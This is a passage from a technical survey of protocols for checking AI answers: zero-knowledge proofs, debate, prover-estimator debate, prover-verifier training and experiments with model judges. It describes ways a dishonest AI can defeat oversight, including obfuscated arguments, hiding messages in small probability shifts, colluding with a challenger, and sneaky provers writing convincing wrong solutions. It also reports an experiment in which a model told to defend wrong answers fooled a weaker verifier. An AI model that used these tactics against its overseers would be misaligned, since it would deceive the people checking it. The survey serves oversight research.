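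All their protocols also require a written rule specifying which questions to ask people and how to combine the answers. The organiser has such a rule for counting favourable comments, but may not have one for deciding whether next year's programme is good. Chen and colleagues leave open how to verify a task when nobody knows how to write such a rule for it.

### Checking a conclusion without seeing the data

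Spot checks also require the verifier to see some of the material. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) consider cases where the material is confidential. An employer may want to know that an AI was right to declare an employee fit to work at heights. The answer depends on a doctor's judgement of the employee's medical records, which the employer shouldn't see. A company may want evidence that a drug candidate has the properties an AI claims for it, while the developer keeps the molecule's structure secret.

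A proof is *zero-knowledge* if the verifier learns nothing from it except that the claim is true. The coin test with the two-coloured sheet is an example, at least if the verifier follows the rules. Chiesa and colleagues ask whether every computation that consults an oracle has a zero-knowledge proof. They don't require the verifier to be faster than the computation, because an employer might accept a slow check to protect someone's privacy.

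When a claim can be checked only with laboratory tests, an AI provably cannot always convince a verifier that it is true while keeping the details secret. Suppose there are 2^100 possible molecules and 100 laboratory tests, and each molecule has an independent 50% chance of passing each test. The AI claims to know a molecule that passes every test. About 37% of the time, no such molecule exists. A dishonest AI can then pick any molecule and act exactly as an honest AI would if that molecule had passed. The verifier can detect this only by asking the laboratory about that molecule, which requires knowing its structure. A verifier who reliably catches false claims must therefore also learn the molecule's structure when the AI is telling the truth.

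The risks of rejecting a true claim, accepting a false one and letting the verifier find a molecule that passes must add up to more than 36%. The result rules out even *witness hiding*, a weaker kind of privacy in which the verifier may learn part of the secret but can't recover all of it or find another molecule that would pass. It also applies to debate, in which a second AI challenges the first. Robustness doesn't solve the problem either, because a single spot check can reveal a molecule's entire structure.

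The proof depends on a random oracle, as does the theorem of Barbara and colleagues. But related molecules often behave alike in real tests, so private checks may still be possible for particular tests.

Chiesa and colleagues also show how to avoid the problem if the oracle signs its answers. The laboratory attaches a digital signature to each result. Anyone can verify the signature with the laboratory's public key, but only the laboratory can produce it. The AI keeps the results secret and proves that it has a complete set of signed results that support its claim. Checking signatures is an ordinary computation that doesn't consult the oracle, so standard zero-knowledge proofs work. These proofs are also quick to check, and the computation doesn't have to be robust.

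The method assumes that suitable hash functions exist and that the signer is trustworthy. The signer, a laboratory or doctor, sees all the confidential data in the questions, and must keep the data and the signing key private and sign only genuine answers.

Signatures would work for the contract too, even though a single faulty passage decides the result. A lawyer could read each of the 1,000 passages and sign a verdict on it, and any number of clients could then verify the overall claim without reading the contract. But the lawyer would still have to make all 1,000 judgements, even if the AI could predict the verdicts, because the AI can't sign them.

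## Adding a second AI to challenge the first

If one of a contract's 1,000 passages is faulty, a client who relies on one AI has to check 950 of them at random to have a 95% chance of finding the fault. A second AI, rewarded for finding faults, can read the whole contract and name the passage it thinks is faulty. A lawyer then has to read only that passage, if the second AI can find the fault and has a reason to report it.

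*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a contest called *debate*, in which two AIs take turns making short statements for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. One AI can win only if the other loses. The proposal rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game.

The rules are meant to help the side that refutes. In competitive debating, speakers lose points for leaving an opponent's arguments unanswered, but under these rules a debater can win by showing one flaw in one argument. Without a rule like this, the honest side can have the harder job. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes questions on which the honest debater must reveal a whole list of facts to prove its answer, while the dishonest one only has to avoid revealing any of them.

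### Halving a disagreement

Suppose the conference has 1,024 invoices, and an AI claims that they come to £51,400. The true total is £51,300, because the AI has counted one £50 invoice as £150. A second AI, the challenger, disputes the total. They proceed as follows:

1. The prover splits the invoices into two halves and states a total for each. The judge checks that the two figures add up to the claimed total.
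2. The challenger says which half has the wrong total.
3. They repeat these steps with that half until one invoice is left.
4. The judge compares the prover's figure for that invoice with the invoice itself.

In the first round, the prover might say that each half comes to £25,700. The second half really comes to £25,600, so the challenger picks that half. Ten rounds reduce 1,024 invoices to one. By then the judge has done ten additions and needs to look only at that invoice, which is for £50.

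If a total is false, two figures that add up to it cannot both be true. The prover can choose which half to put the error in but can't remove it, and a challenger who can add will follow it to a single invoice. If the total is true, an honest prover gives true figures in every round, so the last invoice matches the prover's figure no matter which halves the challenger picks. The honest side therefore always wins, whereas checking one random invoice would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of exposing this error.

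The method works just as well when each item needs a human judgement. Suppose 480 of 1,000 visitors' comments are favourable, and an AI claims that 501 are. The spot checks that work with a single AI can't settle a result this close. In a debate, the two AIs keep halving the list until they have narrowed their disagreement to one comment, which a person then reads.

### Long computations with a simple judge

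Irving and colleagues proved that if both AIs play perfectly, a debate with polynomially many statements lets a polynomial-time judge settle any problem in PSPACE. With one statement, the first AI offers a proof and the judge checks it, which covers the problems in NP. If the second AI can reply, the debate can also settle claims such as "this plan works whatever the objection", and each further exchange allows claims with another layer of move and countermove.

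A long computation can be halved in the same way as a list of invoices. The prover states what the computer's memory contains at the halfway point, and the challenger says which half contains an error. Forty rounds reduce a trillion steps to one, which the judge checks.

Shamir's protocol also reaches PSPACE, with only one prover, but its judge checks algebra at points that don't correspond to any real step of the computation. In a debate, the judge checks a real step, which can be a question to a person, so debate relativises. The argument that a single prover must fail relied on a dishonest AI that sends the same messages whether or not one hidden verdict is different. A challenger defeats that argument by telling the judge which verdict to check.

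The theorem assumes that both AIs have unlimited computing power. The challenger has to know what the memory should contain in the middle of a trillion steps to choose the right half. The halving method also needs a computation that gives the same result every time, and people's judgements often don't.

### A fixed number of human judgements

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, removed the need for unlimited computing power for one large class of problems. Their simplest protocol has three steps:

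1. The prover writes out every step of the computation, including its prediction of each human judgement.
2. The challenger names one step that it says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, asking a person at most one question.

The judge doesn't read the rest. For a computation of *T* steps, the honest side needs only about *T* × log *T* steps, and it wins even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not grow with *T*.

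A second version allows for disagreement among human raters. In the paper's example, the prover reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and must leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw. It predicts that three quarters of raters would see such a flaw in one study. If the challenger disputes this prediction, raters judge the study, and the prover wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three quarters.

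This version requires small errors to have a limited effect on the final answer. If no judgement's probability shifts by more than some amount, the final answer's probability may shift by at most *K* times that amount. The number of human judgements is proportional to *K*², so it is fixed if *K* is, but it can still be enormous. With the constants in the published protocol and *K* = 1, the judge would collect about 20 million verdicts on the disputed step, because the test must detect a discrepancy of 1/600. The researchers also checked a version of this theorem in Lean, with different constants.

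Both versions require a written argument that people could check in full if they had the time. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an online post about this work, explains why an AI may be unable to provide one. The AI may have learned shortcuts from its training data that solve a problem in a few steps, none of which a person can judge. Spelling out the same reasoning in steps that people can judge might take more time than the AI has.

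### How much the judge has to read

The judge also has to find the disputed step in the transcript. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how many bits the judge must read to do this. In their model, both debaters see the input and have unlimited computing power. They can write as much as they like, and the judge chooses which bits of the input and the debate to read. The *debate query complexity* of a problem is the smallest number of bits the judge can read that always lets the honest side win.

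Suppose the computation is a circuit of logic gates, each combining two bits into one. The prover writes down the output of every gate, and the challenger writes down the number of a gate whose output is wrong. The judge reads that number, the gate's claimed output and its two inputs, which total log₂ *s* + 3 bits for a circuit of *s* gates, or 23 bits for about a million gates.

Another method suits shallow circuits, in which no path from input to output passes through many gates. The debaters trace a path from the final output back to an input, taking turns to choose which wire to follow. The judge reads their choices and the input bit they reach, which together come to one bit more than the circuit's depth. A circuit with a million gates and a depth of 1,000 would need 1,001 bits, so the first method is far better there.

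In any debate, the judge must read at least log₂ *n* bits if the answer depends on all *n* bits of the input. A judge who reads *ℓ* bits, choosing each one based on the bits already read, has fewer than 2^*ℓ* places they might look. If *ℓ* is less than log₂ *n*, there is some input bit the judge will never read. Take two inputs that differ only in that bit and have different answers. Each debater can argue as if the input that favours its side were the real one. The judge then sees the same debate in both cases and must get one of them wrong. For a million input bits, the minimum is 20. Letting the judge choose bits at random, with an error rate of up to one third, lowers the bound by only three bits.

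Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that the problems debate can settle efficiently are exactly those the judge can decide by reading a number of bits proportional to log *n*. These problems form the class PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with some fixed extra information for each input length. To keep the reading this short, the prover also writes out the judge's calculation, and the challenger points to an error in it.

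They conclude that an input of a million bits needs only about 20 queries, however complex the problem. Their theorem doesn't quite show this, because 20 is the minimum and the upper limit depends on the length of the judge's original calculation. If that calculation took *n*³ gates, where *n* is the number of input bits, the formula gives 63 bits. That is still very little to read, and a computer could read most of it for the judge. The larger obstacle is that the theorem relies on debaters with unlimited computing power, and a real challenger may be unable to find the faulty gate.

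### Flaws that neither side can find

Debaters can avoid writing out a very long argument by breaking a claim into a few subclaims and expanding only the one the challenger disputes. The invoice debate does this, and it works because the challenger can add up each half.

A dishonest prover can break a false claim into parts in a way that keeps the challenger from finding which part is false. Suppose the prover claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two primes that neither AI knows. The prover divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains one. The challenger can use a fast test called Miller–Rabin to show that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal a factor. To identify which range the prover is wrong about, either AI would have to find a factor, and nobody has published a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer.

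*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that in the *obfuscated arguments problem*, the opponent can do no better than guess at random which part of the prover's claim is false. If the prover divides its claim into ten parts, repeats this for each part through five levels, and only one claim at the bottom is false, the opponent will find it in one out of 100,000 debates on average.

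The judge has no good way to rule on such a debate. If the prover wins whenever the challenger fails to locate a flaw, the judge accepts false claims. If the challenger can win by saying there must be a flaw somewhere, it can defeat true claims too. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes obfuscation as a way for the dishonest side to force a draw.

### Making the prover point to the error

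*Prover-estimator debate*, which dates from 2025, makes the prover do the searching. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe a corrected version, because the first one defined a key condition wrongly and its main theorem failed. The second AI is now an estimator, and it never has to find a flaw:

1. The prover breaks its claim into subclaims.
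2. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims.
3. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it says is wrong, and says whether the figure is too high or too low.
4. They repeat these steps with that subclaim. In the last round, a person's judgement replaces the estimate.

The prover earns more the further off the estimate was, but only if it gets the direction of the error right. It can also earn rewards along the way by catching the estimator being inconsistent from one round to the next.

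Suppose one of ten subclaims is false, and neither AI knows which. The estimator reports that exactly one is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. The subclaim the prover picks is probably true, in which case the estimate is only ten percentage points too low. If the prover obfuscates again at the next level, the gap shrinks to one point. The prover gets almost no reward, and the estimator has reported from the start that the main claim is false.

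But an estimator could use the same trick against an honest prover. If all ten subclaims are true and the conclusion needs every one, the estimator can still give each a 90% chance and call the conclusion false. The honest prover can only point to an error of ten percentage points on any one subclaim.

The protocol therefore needs arguments that don't depend on any single subclaim. An argument is *ρ-stable* if, when every subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρε of changing. For a chain of ten steps that must all hold, ρ is 10. Suppose instead the claim is that most of 300 studies support a drug, and 200 of them do. Changing the conclusion takes errors in at least 50 of those 200, so each one must have a 25% chance of being wrong before the conclusion could be certain to change. Here ρ is 4.

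An honest prover that has a stable argument and can answer every question about it can win no matter what the estimator does. The reward grows by a factor of ρ each round, so a late success makes up for earlier losses. The protocol needs stability only to accept true claims. A prover with an unstable argument tends to lose, whether its claim is true or false.

The protection against false claims holds on average over many questions, so the judge may still get individual ones wrong. It also requires a good estimator. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that such an estimator exists and needs not too much more computing power than the prover, but their upper bound on its size grows as 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims at each level. With ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion. Their proof constructs the estimator using the true answers, which nobody has in practice, so developers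 would have to hope that training finds something similar.

### Choosing subclaims at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol that protects every individual question. The prover states which subclaims are true, and the challenger calculates ρ for that argument. If ρ is above an agreed limit, the prover loses immediately. Otherwise, the challenger picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the prover has to defend it.

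Suppose the prover claims that most of 99 papers support a conclusion, and lists 66 that do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of the 66 don't support the conclusion, so checking one at random has more than a one in four chance of exposing an error. If the prover had listed only 50, there might be only one error, and the challenger might have to check all 50 papers to find it.

With *d* levels of subclaims, one debate catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*. For three levels and a ρ of 4, that minimum is 1 in 64, so 191 debates catch the false claim at least 95% of the time. Each debate ends with one human judgement, so a person makes 191 judgements, while the full argument would have 970,299 claims at the bottom level if each claim had 99 subclaims.

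The challenger in this protocol has to understand how the subclaims combine, but it doesn't need to know which ones are false, so an ordinary program could play its part. Where nobody can locate the flaw, debate therefore relies on random checks of a claim that can tolerate some errors, which is also what makes questioning one AI work. One practical advantage over Chen and colleagues' protocols for a single AI is that nobody has to write out the whole computation beforehand, because the prover can break the problem down as the debate proceeds.

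Li and colleagues prove that no other protocol can do much better if the only way to learn about human judgement is to ask for it. When every level has a sensitivity of at least ρ, the number of queries must grow in proportion to ρ^*d*. This total includes the challenger's queries, which in practice are predictions of what a person would say. If the challenger can predict the verdict on every claim at the bottom, it can find the flaw itself, and then one human judgement is enough.

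### What a winning argument can also convey

A debate that ends with the right verdict may still influence the judge in other ways. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of an AI that has to show that a bridge is unsafe. It can choose accurate evidence that also suggests maintenance was neglected, though nobody asked it to settle that question.

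Holland and colleagues analyse the 2023 protocol for judgements on which people disagree. The prover has to state a probability at each step, and the judge tolerates small errors. A prover with a hidden message can therefore shift all its probabilities slightly up or slightly down, depending on the message. Holland and colleagues prove that if the shifts are small enough, the prover wins about as often as it would without them. But the transcript reveals more about the message as the debate goes on.

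The result assumes that the judge doesn't already know the message, that the outcome of each step is uncertain and that the challenger tests one step at a time. With the protocol's published constants, the shifts must stay below 1/2,400, and the guaranteed leak becomes large only after millions of steps. A choice between correct answers can carry a message much faster. If a contract has eight faulty passages and an AI can correctly name any one of them, its choice can convey three bits.

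Holland and colleagues suggest letting the challenger dispute the average error over many steps. Honest errors tend to cancel out, while a constant shift remains. Averaging over 100 steps can reveal a shift ten times smaller, but the judge then has to check all 100 steps instead of one. The method works against steady shifts in one direction, but the transcript could still contain other messages.

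### A weak or colluding challenger

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), which reports an experiment with judges, describes debate as a contest between two equally capable AIs. Theorems about debate differ in how closely the two AIs' abilities must match. In the 2023 protocol, the honest AI can be far weaker than its opponent, as long as it can carry out the whole computation. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator may need more computing power than the prover.

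The halving method needs a challenger that picks the right half every time. If it has a 10% chance of choosing wrongly in each round, it reaches the false invoice in only 35% of debates. Running seven debates gives it a 95% chance of reaching the invoice at least once, and an honest prover with a true total would still win all seven. But these figures assume the challenger's mistakes are independent. Two copies of the same model are evenly matched, but they probably make many of the same mistakes, and a challenger that makes the same mistake as the prover has no basis for objecting.

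The method fails if the two AIs collude. The scoring gives each AI a reason to expose the other only if it values winning more than what it could gain by cooperating. If both want the judge to accept the false total, the challenger can pick a correct half in the first round, and every figure after that will be true. A judge who suspects this has to go back to checking invoices at random.

Some of the protocols have partial safeguards. In the 2023 protocol, the AIs generate each random number by adding together one number from each of them, so the result is random if either AI is honest. Two colluding AIs could fix the result, but the version checked in Lean prevents this by taking its random numbers from an outside source. The judge can also question a fresh copy of an AI, which hasn't seen the dispute and so can't tailor its answer to it. However, copies of one model may give the same false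 answer without communicating.

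## Training AIs to give answers that can be checked

Debate and the protocols with one prover all need an honest AI that can back up its true claims. An AI may find the right answer but present it in a way nobody can check, so the verifier has to reject it. Developers can train an AI to give checkable answers by rewarding it whenever a verifier accepts them, but this may also reward false answers that the verifier accepts by mistake.

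### A game between two learners

In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021), Anil, Zhang and colleagues trained two neural networks together, a prover and a verifier. The verifier earns points for answering a yes-or-no question correctly. The prover earns points whenever the verifier says yes, even if the right answer is no.

In their simplest task, the prover sees a single digit, 0 or 1, and sends the verifier one symbol. The verifier sees only the symbol and has to say whether the digit is 1. The prover can send "1" only if the digit is 1, and "0" only if it is 0, but it can send other symbols, such as "A", in either case. Only a "1" therefore proves that the digit is 1. In a valid proof system, the prover sends "1" whenever it can, and the verifier answers yes only when it receives "1".

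Training should lead to an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on. Whether that equilibrium is a valid proof system depends on which side commits to a strategy first.

Suppose the verifier goes first and says yes only to "1". The prover's best response is to send "1" whenever the digit is 1, and no message will get a yes when the digit is 0, so the verifier is always right. If the verifier also said yes to "A", the prover would send "A" when the digit was 0, so the verifier has a reason to keep the strict rule.

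Now suppose the prover goes first. If it commits to sending "1" whenever it can, the verifier can infer that any other symbol means 0. If the prover always sends "A", the verifier can only guess. The verifier's probability of saying yes averages one half either way, but the prover's penalty in each case is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is very large for a confident no. If the verifier is never more than 99% confident, the average penalty is 2.3 for a prover that sends proofs and 0.7 for one that always sends "A", so the prover does best by always sending "A" and giving the verifier no information.

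| Order of play | Result |
|---|---|
| Verifier commits, then the question appears | Every equilibrium is a valid proof system |
| Both commit at once, then the question appears | Some equilibria are valid, but in others the verifier ignores the prover |
| Prover commits, then the verifier, then the question appears | The prover withholds information |
| The question appears before the verifier commits | The verifier can adopt the rule "always say yes" or "always say no", whichever is right for that question |

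Letting the verifier commit first matches the theory of interactive proofs, where a fixed procedure has to withstand every possible prover. This takes a lot of computation, so Anil and colleagues trained both networks as if they moved simultaneously. They then froze the verifier and continued training the prover against it. The verifier still accepted every true claim and no false ones. In the same test, a verifier that had been trained with an always-helpful prover accepted every false claim. A verifier trained only with helpful provers can learn that "A" means yes without requiring a proof.

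### Training for legibility

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, applied this idea to school mathematics problems, using models from OpenAI's now old GPT-4 family. When they rewarded a model only for correct answers, its accuracy rose, but its solutions became long and eventually unintelligible. They then tried to keep the solutions *legible*, meaning easy for people to check:

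1. Train a small verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers.
2. Train a larger prover in two roles. In the helpful role, reward it for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. In the sneaky role, reward it for convincing but incorrect solutions.
3. Add the new solutions to the verifier's training data, and repeat both steps from the original models.

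To see whether people benefited too, the researchers gave 75 raters 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected about 16,000 verdicts. Over successive rounds, the raters became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, those solutions were as legible as the original model's, and more of them were correct.

However, the helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports accuracies of 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other model. This loss is called the *legibility tax*.

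Kim and Lee use two models to avoid the loss of accuracy that comes from training one model to be both correct and easy to check. They train a solver only to find correct answers, and a translator to rewrite its solutions in a form that a small verifier can check, without changing the answer. In their experiment with small, old models, the solver got 57.0% of problems right, and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time. A single model trained to do both got 22.3%, but it had no room to reason before writing its solution, which may explain part of the gap. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

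### When persuasion earns the reward

The sneaky prover shows what can go wrong when a model trains against a weak verifier. In one problem, two people share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet. A gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. The verifier gave a high score to the sneaky prover's solution, which adds up the areas correctly but then gives 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25, so the two people need four gallons and owe $100 each. The correct quotient is 2.875, so three gallons are enough and each person owes $75.

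Sneaky solutions from later rounds contained subtler errors, and people judged them less accurately. This result comes from a pilot study in which ten raters saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue may have contributed to the decline.

A prover can learn to give wrong answers that the verifier scores highly, even without instructions to deceive. In another experiment, Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score, whether or not its answer was right. They continued each round until fewer than 20% of the prover's answers were correct. Retraining the verifier on these solutions generally made it harder to exploit, but they found no clear evidence that it made the solutions easier for people to judge.

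The verifier can also learn to recognise which prover wrote a solution instead of checking the argument. Early in training, the two provers wrote so differently that a very small model could tell them apart almost perfectly. A verifier that relies on style will fail as soon as a false solution reads like the helpful prover's work.

A larger verifier gives some protection. After the first round, a verifier with about a hundredth of the prover's computing power withstood every attack, each of which lasted up to 8,000 training steps. A verifier with a thousandth remained exploitable until the fifth round. But a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool, perhaps because the prover could predict its mistakes. These tests show how hard it was to find a convincing false solution with particular methods, but they do not establish soundness, which has to hold against any prover.

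### Letting the verifier ask questions

In both experiments, the prover sends one message and the verifier cannot reply. Hammond and Adam-Day show that such a game can cover only problems in NP, where a short written proof is enough. In *neural interactive proofs*, the networks exchange several messages and learn what to ask and how to answer, which in principle covers PSPACE. A verifier that can question two provers separately and compare their answers could handle a still larger class.

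Hammond and Adam-Day compared these designs with debate on two tasks. In the first, the verifier had to decide whether two networks of about ten points were identical except for their labels. It learned to do this almost perfectly with one prover and several messages, while the other designs did not improve its performance. The verifier can pick a point in one network and ask the prover for its counterpart in the other, which it can't do without sending messages.

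The second task was to judge whether a Python program met its specification. Half the programs contained a deliberate bug, typically a change of about seven characters. GPT-4o was the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini was the verifier. Every design helped a little, and the two with questioning helped the most, with a gain of about 11% over a verifier trained alone. Part of that gain came from a weak baseline. The verifier working alone also became much more accurate when the researchers stabilised training by sometimes replacing the verifier's guess with the right answer.

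They also counted the programs that a verifier misjudged in all ten attempts, because a prover that can identify those programs can fool the verifier every time, even if the verifier's average accuracy is high. Their theorem therefore requires training to minimise the worst-case error, whereas ordinary training minimises the average error.

### Learned verifiers and their two kinds of error

A verifier's average error rate is even less reliable when the AI can revise its work, because each new attempt is another chance for a faulty argument to get through. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) add in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that the revised arguments may no longer resemble the ones the verifier was trained on, so its measured error rate may not apply to them.

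They propose a stricter goal, which is that the verifier should accept no faulty arguments on most problems. Suppose developers have a million candidate verifiers, one of which is perfect. If the training data includes every correct solution to each problem, about 1,700 problems are enough to find, with 95% confidence, a verifier that meets this goal on 99% of new problems and accepts all their correct solutions. If the data includes only one randomly chosen correct solution per problem, the number of problems needed can grow in proportion to the number of candidates.

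A verifier that never accepts a faulty step may have to reject many good ones. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 kinds of reasoning step is invalid, and the verifier has no information about which. To never accept the invalid kind, it must reject each kind the first time it appears, and so could reject 999 valid steps. If it may accept one faulty step, it can accept everything until someone corrects it, and make only one mistake. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) works out the best possible trade-off between accepting faulty steps and rejecting valid ones for any set of candidate verifiers.

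They argue that false acceptances usually do more harm than false rejections, because the AI will build on a faulty step but can try again after a false rejection. Without retries, an AI with a 50% chance of getting each of ten steps right completes all ten correctly only 0.1% of the time. With a perfect verifier and up to ten attempts at each step, it succeeds 99% of the time.

### Models that prove each answer

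If developers write the verifier themselves and prove that it is sound, its soundness doesn't depend on training. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues call a model *self-proving* if it can usually convince such a verifier that its answers are right (*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, 2024). They train the model either by having it imitate records of successful proofs or by rewarding it when the verifier accepts.

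In their experiment, Amit and colleagues trained a model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove its answer. For 252 and 198 the answer is 18. One possible proof is the equation

4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18.

To check a model's claim that 18 is the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198, the verifier confirms that 18 divides both numbers and that 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide 18 because of this equation, so no common divisor can be larger. If the model answered 9, it would need a similar equation that equals 9. Training can't teach the model to find one, because every sum or difference of whole-number multiples of 252 and 198 is a multiple of 18.

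A model that is 90% accurate on average may still be wrong about the question a user cares about. With a self-proving model, the user can run the verifier on that particular answer. Suppose the model gives and proves the right answer to 90% of questions, and the verifier has at most a 1% chance of accepting any wrong answer. Out of 1,000 questions, the user would accept 900 right answers and, on average, at most one wrong one. If training goes badly, the model proves fewer answers, but the verifier's chance of accepting any wrong answer is still at most 1%.

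Amit and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way to train language models, follows the same scheme. But automatic checks during training do not give users this guarantee unless users can also run a sound check on each new answer. The verifier's code must also be free of bugs, because training rewards any proof the verifier accepts, including one that exploits a bug.

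This protection is only partial when the verifier is a person, because an AI trained on people's verdicts may learn to present evidence in ways that make their checks less reliable.

### What current models can prove

*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether current models can convince sound verifiers without special training. Its benchmark, Merlin-Bench, has 100 cases, including the test with shuffled networks. Every claim is true, and a verifier would accept a false one with probability at most one in eight million. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved an average of 62 claims, and the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra proved 41. The benchmark includes only claims that Sol could prove within ten minutes when it had the solution, so in each failure the verifier rejected a true claim that Sol could have proved with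 that help.

In eight of the 40 cases that required several rounds of questions, Sol had the right method but still failed. Practical advice, such as recording the verifier's messages and leaving time for the final answer, raised Terra's score on all 40 cases from 9 to 14. A strategy for the specific problem raised it to 22.

The skill also partly carries over between tasks. Sol wrote a guide based on its attempts at the abstract problems, and Terra used it on 48 tasks with practical checkers such as Lean. Terra's pass rate was 51% with this guide and 36% with a guide written without those attempts. On two outside benchmarks, the gains were only about four and five percentage points.

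## What experiments with human and model judges have found

An equation can prove that a number is the greatest common divisor of two others, but most questions in science, law or medicine have no such proof, so the verifier has to judge an argument. Experiments can measure how often these judgements are right, but they can't establish soundness.

### One model questions another

In May 2026, Sedoc and colleagues introduced *prover-verifier deliberation*, in which language models play both roles without special training. For a multiple-choice question, it works as follows:

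1. The prover picks an answer and supports it with three to five subclaims that the verifier can check separately.
2. The verifier accepts the answer, rejects it or challenges the subclaim that looks weakest.
3. After a challenge, the prover defends the subclaim or changes its answer, and the verifier decides again. If the verifier reaches no decision in 12 turns, the answer counts as rejected.

The system treats an answer as reliable only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it. Zhang and colleagues used the 198 graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond and 513 questions from the harder Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The table gives the counts they published in September 2026, where "accepted" means accepted without a change of answer.

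| Questions | Prover and verifier | Right first answers accepted | Wrong first answers accepted | Accuracy of accepted answers | Accuracy of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 101 of 151 | 7 of 47 | 93.5% | 51.1% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 83 of 153 | 2 of 45 | 97.6% | 62.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 109 of 190 | 3 of 8 | 97.3% | 90.7% |
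| HLE | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24 of 96 | 134 of 417 | 15.2% | 22.3% |
| HLE | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 158 of 215 | 110 of 298 | 59.0% | 31.0% |

The May paper gives different GPQA Diamond figures for Sonnet and Haiku. It reports that Haiku accepted 77% of the answers instead of 55%, and that 84.2% of the accepted answers were right.

On GPQA Diamond, GPT-5.4-mini accepted right answers about 12 times as often as wrong ones, so its acceptance raised the odds that an answer was right by a factor of about 12. For Haiku, the factor was about 4.5. Passing five rounds of the coin test with the two-coloured sheet multiplies the odds by 32, whichever prover who cannot see two colours takes the test. The factor of 12 is an average for one prover and rests on only two accepted wrong answers.

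The answers a weak verifier accepts can also be highly accurate when most of the answers it checks are right. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 190 of the 198 questions before any discussion. Flash-Lite then rejected over 40% of those right answers and accepted three of the eight wrong ones.

### When the verifier knows too little

On HLE, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong answers and 25% of its right ones. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it could not evaluate at all. These results give no reason to treat Haiku's acceptance as a sign that an answer was right. They also don't establish that it was a sign of a wrong answer, because the difference in accuracy between accepted answers and the rest could be due to chance.

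Sedoc and colleagues say that users can tell from this collapse, even without an answer key, that the task is beyond the verifier's ability. But the researchers could detect the collapse only because they had an answer key. A user without one would have seen Haiku accept about three answers in ten, and could have mistaken it for a strict verifier.

Stronger models did better on the same questions, though not in every subject. When Gemini 3.1 Pro questioned GPT-5.5, 76.7% of the accepted mathematics answers were right, compared with 27.6% of the rest. In engineering, 31.2% of the accepted answers were right, compared with 55.6% of the rest, but there were only 25 questions. For Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, the May paper reports an advantage of 4.3 points for accepted answers. Zhang and colleagues could not recompute it, because the records for that pair omit changes of answer.

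### Asking again instead of asking questions

A simpler way to pick out reliable answers is *self-consistency*, putting the same question to a model several times and trusting an answer that never varies. Sedoc and colleagues asked Sonnet each GPQA Diamond question eight times. It gave the same answer every time on 72% of the questions, and 91.5% of those answers were right. A version of deliberation in which Haiku had to make at least one challenge accepted 65% of the answers, of which 89.9% were right. It used about six model calls per question instead of eight but did slightly worse on both measures.

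The two methods worked better together. Of the 107 answers that passed both, 96.3% were right. Of the 22 that passed only deliberation, 59.1% were right, about the same as the 58.8% for answers that passed neither. Haiku's acceptance was therefore useful mainly as a further check on answers that Sonnet already gave consistently.

A separate verifier seems to help. Accepted answers were about 14 percentage points more accurate than the rest when Sonnet played both roles in a single call, compared with 32 points when Haiku was the verifier.

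### Provers that lie on purpose

In these experiments, the prover defended the answer it judged correct. Zhang and colleagues also tested deliberate deception by giving Sonnet the correct answer to each GPQA Diamond question and telling it to defend a wrong one. Haiku, which was not told this, accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs, or 6.1%. In another test, they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence. Haiku then accepted 18 wrong answers, or 9.1%, but the difference could be due to chance.

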